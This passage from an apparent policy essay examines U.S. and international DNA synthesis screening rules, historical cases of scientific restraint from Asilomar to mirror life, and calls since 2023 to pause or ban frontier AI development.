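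The U.S. government has even less power abroad. It will not pay for life-science research in countries on its list of concerns, or by listed people and institutions anywhere outside the United States. Before funding research elsewhere that could threaten the public, an agency must decide whether local oversight is good enough. These rules do not bind a foreign laboratory that takes no American money, and the policy only "encourages" the rest of the world to stop such research.

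### Screening DNA orders

Governments may not have to reach every laboratory if they can control something they all need. Biologists often order DNA from companies, which make it from a sequence the customer sends. The companies can screen orders by checking whether the sequence could be part of something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists in New York reported making a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. One of them said he meant the work as a warning. Some companies were already screening their orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated germs.

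In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that filling an innocent order could involve them in a serious crime. They formed a consortium in 2006, partly to win sensible regulation before something went wrong.

Later that year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended compulsory screening standards. It also thought federally funded scientists should buy only from companies that met them. A government working group preferred voluntary guidance, because officials could change it more easily as science progressed. The Department of Health and Human Services published that guidance in 2010.

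By 2015 most DNA companies were following the voluntary screening code, according to a report cited by Epstein and colleagues. But screening cost money because experts had to look at doubtful orders, and the price of DNA was falling, so a company that skipped the checks could undercut one that did them. Any voluntary code in a competitive market has this weakness, which helps explain why several large DNA companies now want Congress to make screening compulsory.

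The government first made screening a condition of federal research money in April 2024, more than seventeen years after the advisory board had recommended it. The rule was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump's order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the federal office for public health emergencies, then carried a notice that a new version would follow.

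The 2024 rule also included a stricter standard that was to take effect on October 13, 2026. Ram (2026) explained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government made a similar change when it stopped using a list of agents for gain-of-function research. Function is harder to judge than resemblance, so companies needed instructions, but on October 2 Ram wrote that the promised guidance had not appeared. It is unclear whether the standard bound anyone, since Epstein and colleagues thought the 2025 order had already overridden the requirement to screen.

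### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement policy on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. Recipients of federal life-science money must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must check orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

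The same rules apply to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A machine must not run any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, except during limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university.

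The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the government won't enforce it fully until October 2027. 王方 (2026) quoted several experts on the policy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of an article in the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make DNA harder to misuse, though he noted that it binds only researchers with federal funding.

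Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. The policy is supposed to encourage suppliers to screen all their orders, but NTI found nothing in it that would make them do so. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, just as President Trump replaced the one before it.

A statute would be harder to undo and could cover everyone. A bill proposed by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would have the Secretary of Commerce require companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explained that the requirement would apply to every company selling to American customers, with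 audits and tests. A House bill on the same subject went to committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

Compulsory screening has unusually wide support. On June 3, 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for it in an open letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduced. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* listed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The signatories feared that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from making biological weapons, and asked Congress to act in its current session.

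Support has not yet produced a federal law that requires companies to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counted 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most of the 18 are reports, letters, executive orders and bills. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early.

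### Choke points

A choke point is a supply or step that many users need and few actors provide. DNA synthesis is a good candidate because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material, which even someone with a dangerous design from an AI system would still need. Mehta and Hopkins called it the key choke point for intercepting misuse.

A rule has to reach far fewer parties when it applies at a choke point, such as the companies that make synthetic DNA. By Sotos's count, a rule for everyone who had published on genetic techniques would have had to cover about 1.56 million people. A rule for DNA synthesis companies would have to cover more than 700 known providers worldwide, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly one company for every 2,200 authors, and companies are easier to inspect because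 they advertise and keep accounts.

But 700 companies is still a lot for a choke point, and outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. The count also gives small and large firms equal weight, and the major suppliers commonly screen. The figures therefore probably overstate how much DNA goes unchecked, though nobody seems to know by how much.

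Free screening tools make it cheaper for small companies to join. SecureDNA compares orders with a list of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted, so a company does not have to reveal its customer's design and nobody can read the list. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also wanted DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, which matters because honest scientists would have reason to resent a slow or expensive system.

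A government weapons programme like the Soviet one could largely avoid screening because it would have little need of commercial suppliers. Gigi Gronvall, who had worried that the gain-of-function policy would discourage useful research, called screening necessary but only one of many measures. According to 王方, she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or man-made.

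### One country's rule in other countries' markets

Rules outside the United States are mostly weaker or unfinished. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require screening by every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the Union to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

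China has no national policy on screening DNA orders, although ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimated that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are there. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, have joined an international industry group and attest that they screen their orders. The article proposed that the US and Chinese governments discuss screening in their AI talks, because neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

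An American rule could have some effect abroad without an international agreement. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If Congress required screening for all of these purchases, foreign companies would have to comply or lose those customers. Mehta and Hopkins thought such a rule could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

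Fukuyama used the approval of medicines as his model for aligning national rules. This model suits DNA screening better than ethical limits, because a company that sells DNA in many countries saves money if all of them accept the same certificate.

Market access gives regulators limited leverage. A company can check only its American orders, and a supplier that never sells to Americans has no American sales to lose. Half of the orders may carry much less than half of the risk, because someone planning an attack would not choose a supplier the way an ordinary customer does. The strategy works best on companies that already care about their reputation, and many of those were screening before any government asked them to.

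### What a leaky rule can do

A rule that only delays a catastrophe is worth more if people use the extra time to prepare. Suppose vaccines and detection will be good enough in 20 years to stop the catastrophe completely. In the small invented group of 1,000 actors, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 86% without a rule. If a rule stops 90% of the actors, the chance falls to about 18%. In the large group, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen before the defences were ready, even with this rule.

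A leaky rule therefore does the most good while few people have a dangerous ability. This is a reason to regulate early, though Collingridge's dilemma makes early regulation difficult. A government should also not judge a rule only by whether someone could escape it, because in the small group the leaky rule would prevent the catastrophe in about four-fifths of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

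Deterrence can also help. An attacker has to find people, space and materials, among other things, and might be caught at any step. If five separate steps each carried a 20% chance of exposure, the total chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Records and reports to the police raise the chance at each step. They also help investigators trace material afterwards, which could discourage someone who wants to escape punishment but would matter much less to someone who expects to die in the attack.

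### A world authority

Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought that national rules and voluntary codes could not be enough (*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, 2007). He agreed with Joy that the new technologies might cause an apocalypse, but he thought relinquishing them was impossible because countries wanted the benefits and needed research to defend themselves against those that cheated. He also thought that giving up technology might be riskier over several decades, since people need it to protect themselves from natural epidemics and asteroids.

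He proposed international agreements that would cover private, academic and government laboratories. Agencies would inspect the laboratories, track dangerous materials and monitor scientific publications for worrying lines of research. A country that refused to cooperate would face penalties, from economic sanctions to military force. His closest precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the safe use of nuclear power and investigates countries suspected of using it to hide a weapons programme.

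Hughes acknowledged that governments do not want foreigners inspecting their military laboratories and that companies fear losing their secrets. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. Dangerous biological research also needs much less space than a bomb programme, so inspectors would have more trouble finding it.

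The Biological Weapons Convention met the same resistance. It had no inspection system, and countries spent years negotiating one. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement but remained a member of the convention, although Hughes wrote that it withdrew. Developing countries had also caused difficulty by insisting that the treaty help them obtain biotechnology for peaceful purposes. That demand was reasonable, since a country without laboratories gains little from a treaty that only imposes restrictions.

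Military enforcement is the most troubling part of Hughes's plan. He recalled that the mobile weapons laboratories the United States attributed to Iraq had turned out not to exist. An authority with the power to start a war would need very good evidence, which is hard to get when a dangerous laboratory can look like any other. If the authority never used force, a determined government could refuse inspection and put up with the sanctions.

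Hughes admitted that his plan might sound as quixotic as abolishing the technologies, but he thought the institutions had to exist before the first disaster. Some of what he wanted has since happened without a world authority. He supported the geneticist George Church's 2004 proposal that companies screen every DNA order and that governments license the machines that make DNA. Hughes wanted those machines to block the production of dangerous pathogens. The November 2026 policy requires this of benchtop synthesizers, but only for buyers with American federal funding.

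## When research was restrained and when it was not

Scientists and governments have sometimes held back from work they could have done, even though the arguments from speed and from reach both imply that attempts to stop dangerous research will fail. Hughes thought history supported those arguments. After reviewing arms control, he concluded that a complete ban on nuclear, biological or chemical technologies had never been politically feasible, because all of them had peaceful uses.

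Asking the same questions of every case is fairer than picking one famous success or failure to prove a point. The questions are who wanted restraint, how many people could do the work, what they had to give up, whether others could detect a breach, and what happened.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Gene splicing soon became much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses.

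The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. Few laboratories had the materials and the skill, and their leaders mostly knew one another. They also gave up little, since other gene splicing could continue and the halt was short. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. NIH turned these into rules in June 1976.

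*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) warns against remembering Asilomar too fondly. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the scientists mostly discussed technical matters and hardly discussed the people the technology might affect. By Campos's account, they did not start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. Dyson admired the scientists for setting their own limits, but they seem to have done so partly out of fear of lawsuits.

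Scientists found the rules harder to keep than the moratorium. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other laboratories to copy the rat gene for insulin, and used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again, but the story came out within months because other people in the building knew. NIH relaxed most of its restrictions from 1979 onwards, after years without an accident, and insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982. During the moratorium, scientists had stopped an exciting line of work because colleagues asked them to, which many critics of restraint think impossible, but they had been asked to stop only temporarily.

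### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and ordered its stocks destroyed. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed for this. The decision was easier because the armed forces already had nuclear weapons and saw little use for germs that acted slowly and might blow back on their own troops. Nixon kept the defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

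The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not forbid research. It also provides no inspectors. Even an outsider who saw a country's equipment for growing anthrax would have to work out what it was for, because the convention allows countries to grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

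The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organization disguised as a civilian drug maker, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The best evidence came from insiders, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union began violating the convention.

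A later defector, Ken Alibek, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American renunciation was genuine, but it did not reassure people who could not check it. This is evidence against Joy's hope that one country's restraint would encourage others, but not against his argument that the restraint made the country itself safer.

Hughes's generalization fits this case badly. Governments agreed to ban a whole class of weapons while keeping the biology behind it, so peaceful uses made the ban harder to enforce but didn't prevent it.

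### Nuclear weapons

After the Second World War, many scientists asked governments to renounce nuclear weapons. The powers that had them, or were about to, refused. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it. In return they could have nuclear power, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checking that they did not divert the fuel to weapons. In a commentary comparing nuclear weapons with newer biological dangers, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that such agreements had limited the spread of the bomb but not entirely prevented it.

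In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programs and stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These three countries had wanted the weapons and gave them up, so they are better evidence for restraint than countries that signed treaties but were never interested in the bomb.

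A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide, and seismometers can detect a test. Even so, India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and inspectors missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

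The treaty also left the existing nuclear powers free to keep designing weapons, and their arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Nobody gave up the knowledge, so the treaty failed as relinquishment in Joy's sense, but it limited the spread of nuclear weapons much better than Kennedy expected. Confining a contagious germ to nine programmes would offer less protection, since an accident in any one of them could start a worldwide epidemic.

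### Cloned children

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, proved that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Many countries soon outlawed cloning to produce children. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of Japanese cell scientists in September 2025. The participants mostly disliked research bans, but they cited human cloning as a rare example of an international ban that had held.

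The term "international ban" overstates the legal restrictions on cloning children. In 2005 the United Nations could agree only on a nonbinding declaration, and the United States has never passed a federal law against it. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence. There seems to be no evidence of any other cloned child, though a family with one would have good reasons to keep quiet.

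The Japanese scientists' explanation was that cloning had few merits to weigh against the ethical objections. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which removed some of the doubt about whether the method could work in people but did not change the reasons against trying it. Forgoing human cloning meant giving up almost nothing, so it is hard to know how much the laws contributed to the restraint.

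### Edited children

Fukuyama had hoped that a ban on cloning would set a precedent for controlling the genetic design of children. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and claimed to have made the girls resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third edited child was born later. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had already said that such births would be irresponsible without good evidence of safety and broad agreement in society.

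He Jiankui could ignore them because he did not need their help. By 2018 laboratories all over the world used CRISPR, and fertility clinics routinely handled embryos. He kept the project from most of his colleagues, and a Chinese court later found that he had forged the ethical approval. The project became public largely because he wanted credit for it. A clinic that sold the same service discreetly would not have that reason to reveal its work.

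In December 2019 the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. No one else is known to have repeated the experiment. The punishment may have deterred others, or they may have kept their work secret.

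On May 27, 2025, three organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, meaning changes that a child would pass on to its own descendants. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies among others. They argued that there was too little evidence of safety, that the technique was needed in few cases while other therapies were improving quickly, and that there was no worldwide agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025).

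The call has no legal force, as BioNews pointed out, and its sponsors meant it as guidance for legislatures. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, the United States, most of Europe and much of the rest of the world already forbid heritable editing. But the American ban has depended on a clause that Congress must renew in the budget every year. The three organizations repeated their call in November 2025, after news reports about companies trying to make heritable editing acceptable. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected the claim that editing should go ahead because "the technology is ready".

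The organizations object to clinical use, but laboratory work on embryos continues. In June 2026 ISCT highlighted a report that base editing, a method that changes single letters of DNA, had corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others. That August, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the case for waiting at least ten years and mentioned mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry the change.

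The organizations are asking their members to give up little. Most of them treat patients who have already been born, and a scandal over edited babies could harm their own field. The call does not bind the companies that want to sell heritable editing, which would lose a great deal by following it.

### The funding pause on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The reasons included the dispute over the bird flu papers and a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer. The government asked privately funded scientists to join the pause but could not require them to.

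The pause initially stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years, NIH exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to Francis Collins, its director at the time. Exempting almost half suggests that officials had made the original pause too broad. Some of the MERS scientists, for example, were developing animals in which to test treatments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. By early 2019, officials had approved new bird flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the dispute.

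Compliance was easy to secure, because few laboratories did such experiments and most of them needed NIH's money. The benefit of the pause is much harder to judge. Eleven projects stopped for a little over three years, or about 35 laboratory-years in total. Lipsitch and Inglesby put each laboratory's yearly risk of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that the pause prevented a pandemic was between 0.35% and 3.5%, so even on the highest estimate it probably made no difference. On Fouchier's figures, the benefit was practically zero.

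### The price of tighter security

Hardly anyone has measured how much restrictions hinder science. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues tried in a 2010 paper in the journal PNAS, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. Those two laws, passed after the attacks of 2001, barred some people from handling listed pathogens and required background checks, registration and stronger security.

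Dias and her colleagues counted papers, authors and collaborations on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and compared them with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium not on the list. They found that more scientists published more papers on the listed germs after 2002, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research grants as before. Scientists also left the field more often than those who worked on *Klebsiella*, and Americans worked less with foreigners on some anthrax research.

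The rules probably do not explain the whole increase in cost. The government greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters of 2001, and new laboratories and staff take years to produce papers. A count of papers also leaves out any thefts or accidents that the security may have prevented. Still, the study suggests that rules can make research much less efficient without ending it, if someone is willing to keep funding it.

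### Mirror life

Scientists are trying to stop mirror life before anyone can make it, whereas the earlier cases involved things people could already do or nearly do. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

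In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation, a US funding agency, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. The biologist John Glass told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was "cool". He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. According to Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the foundation then awarded $3 million to a team that planned to design, build and safely use synthetic mirror cells.

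Kevin Esvelt, who was studying biological risks with funding from Open Philanthropy, began to worry that such a cell could cause infections nobody could stop. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman hoped so too and asked ecologists and immunologists, but none of them could find a mistake. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined the effort to disprove the danger and became convinced it was real.

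In December 2024 she and 37 others published their warning in the journal Science. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) reasoned as follows:

1. Many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could find food outside the laboratory.
2. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect or fight a mirror germ in people, animals or plants.
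3. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.
4. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout nature.
5. Scientists could make the first mirror bacterium dependent on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could later remove this safeguard.

They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain and estimated that no one would be able to create mirror life for at least a decade. They recommended that no one try to create it, that funders refuse to support such attempts, and that no one make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine or on most research into synthetic cells. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, although the bacteria might be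 a convenient way to manufacture them.

This is close to the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil recommended. It differs from most earlier requests because several of the people asking had wanted to do the work themselves.

### How far the warning has spread

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation quickly announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms, reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025.

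The United States went furthest by including mirror organisms in its July 2026 federal funding ban. But it did not mention mirror genomes or sets of mirror proteins, which Adamala and her colleagues also wanted to prevent.

It is unclear whether everyone has stopped. Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. But in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) noted that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed a widely used mixture of molecules that makes proteins outside cells, told the Japanese meeting that he considered mirror life one of the goals of his field. He thought the work should go ahead if containment could guarantee safety.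 Both accounts may be accurate, since a laboratory can have a distant goal without actively working on it, but the first sounds more reassuring than it should.

Most participants at the Japanese meeting saw no problem with creating fragile, controllable mirror cells under strict laboratory containment. Fujiwara and colleagues reported that most also resisted the idea of forbidden areas of research when they imagined their own work inside one. The artist Ai Hasegawa reminded the participants that AI development had intensified after a 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause.

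### The case against stopping

Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, published the fullest objection, in the journal Nature. Zhu (2025) thought mirror organisms were so far off that restricting basic research now was premature, though he agreed that nobody should create anything that endangers health or the environment. His group took almost four years to make one mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long, and a cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. Nobody has assembled a self-replicating cell even from ordinary biological parts.

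George Church, who signed the warning about mirror life, told a magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start making it from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Finishing would be far harder, and most experts think mirror life is ten to thirty years away.

Other scientists doubt that mirror life would be so dangerous. Some complex sugars on natural germs already come in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognize both. Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, told a second Japanese meeting that a mirror bacterium would be short of nutrients and could not pick up useful genes from natural bacteria, so it might die out before it adapted. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

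These are reasons to think that many mirror bacteria would fail in the wild, but they apply less to a hardy strain engineered to make its own nutrients. Several people at the first Japanese meeting wanted experiments to settle the question, but the decisive experiment would require making a mirror bacterium. Adamala and her colleagues instead proposed testing how mirror molecules interact with immune systems. That could correct part of the analysis without creating anything that reproduces.

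The practical disagreement is mostly about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified mirror version since 2016 because it could produce candidate drugs much faster than chemists can. Adamala considers the mirror ribosome the natural place to stop, because she thinks the path from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly short. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, listed the mirror ribosome as a possible red line.

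Zhu proposed that governments wait to write rules until someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. They would still have time then, because a mirror version would be much harder to make, and waiting would spare useful research for years. But Adamala and her colleagues described how converting a natural bacterium step by step might bypass that checkpoint. Zhu thinks there is too little evidence that this would work. Kalra and colleagues also expected few reliable warning signs, and thought containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. The US government took fourteen months to write a policy on familiar kinds of research, so a late warning could easily be useless.

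There is more agreement on controlling the production of mirror DNA. Adamala and her colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of its ingredients. Daisuke Kiga, a Japanese biologist who would allow fragile mirror cells, thought that controlling the synthesis of mirror genes was the most practical way to keep anyone from upgrading them. Such controls would inconvenience few people while the ingredients remain a specialist product. They would have to apply in China, where Zhu works and the government has funded mirror biology. Kalra and colleagues put cooperation with China first among their recommendations. They also advised the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so. That promise might prevent the kind of mistrust that contributed to the Soviet weapons programme.

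### What the successes had in common

Set side by side, the cases differ in several ways that might explain how they turned out.

| Case | How many could do it | What they gave up | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | A small number of laboratories | Some experiments, briefly | Usually, through colleagues | Halt held, then rules |
| Biological weapons | Several states | A class of weapons | Rarely | One superpower stopped, the other cheated |
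| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Weapons but not reactors | Often | Nine nuclear states |
| Cloned children | Some skilled teams | Very little | Only if someone talked | No confirmed birth |
| Edited children | Many laboratories and clinics | A few possible treatments | Only if someone talked | Three known births |
| Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017 | A few laboratories | 11 projects, for three years | Yes, through grants | Pause held, then review |
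| Mirror life | Nobody yet | A long-term goal | Uncertain | Not created |

Restraint held best where people gave up little. Gene-splicing researchers lost some months of work, the American army lost weapons it hardly valued, and fertility doctors lost a method with very poor odds of success. The Soviet leadership valued biological weapons more and kept them. This pattern explains why scientists have found it easier to discuss mirror life than existing virus research. Wain-Hobson complained that Europeans had seriously debated the distant risks of mirror organisms but had said little about virus experiments that had gone on for twenty years.

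Restraint was also easier when few actors were involved, especially when they shared a funder, but that was not enough. Only a few states could run a large biological weapons programme, and one of the most important broke the rules for two decades. In that case and in He Jiankui's, outsiders could not detect the breach until an insider or the offender revealed it. Inspectors did better with nuclear materials because the equipment is large and the treaty gave them access.

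Halts were short when scientists were eager to do the work. Those on gene splicing and bird flu research lasted a little over three years at most and ended in rules that let most of it resume. The restraints that have lasted for decades either covered things few people wanted or, in the nuclear case, were backed by inspections, sanctions and military alliances. None of these cases is a good precedent for permanently giving up research that many people want and can do in private.

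Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so at least nine combinations have no example, and it is impossible to separate the effect of each condition. The cases also influenced one another. NIH was involved in two of them, and the campaigners against mirror life took Asilomar as a model and signed a statement at a fiftieth-anniversary conference there.

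The sample is biased too. People remember restraint when it causes a public quarrel, but successful restraint often leaves no record. Berg's postponed experiment became known because he went on to lead a famous campaign, but a scientist who drops an idea after a colleague's phone call usually publishes nothing about it. Some failures also stay hidden, and the Soviet programme might have done so if nobody had defected. Some apparent successes involve research that nobody would have pursued anyway. South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and the gene splicers are therefore stronger evidence than four cases would usually be, because the people involved plainly wanted to continue but stopped.

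## Calls to slow or halt AI research

Many AI researchers also want to continue, but some of them have asked for help in slowing down, although Fukuyama had expected scientists to be the first obstacle to that idea. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported that senior executives were among them.

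Since 2023, several other groups have asked for more than the signers did. Some want to pause the training of new models, some want to ban the most powerful kind until it is safe, and some want a treaty that would also forbid research on the methods behind AI. These proposals include close counterparts to Joy's limits on knowledge, his inspections of companies, and Fukuyama's agency with the power to refuse.

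### A six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Other AI work could continue. The signers, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. If the companies would not stop, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

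No leading company stopped after the 2023 letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk started his own AI company that year. Most of the letter's signers were asking other people to stop, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. By contrast, the biologists who called for a halt to gene splicing in 1974 had offered to stop their own experiments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive still thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months (Amodei, 2026). He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people seriously or carry out cyberattacks, and compared studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria.

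He may be right about laboratory work, but governments could have used the time. They had hardly any way to test a model or verify a pause, and they take years to write rules. By 2026 people knew much more about what they needed to control, but slowing down had become far more expensive, as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma.

### A ban with conditions

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bengio signed again, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

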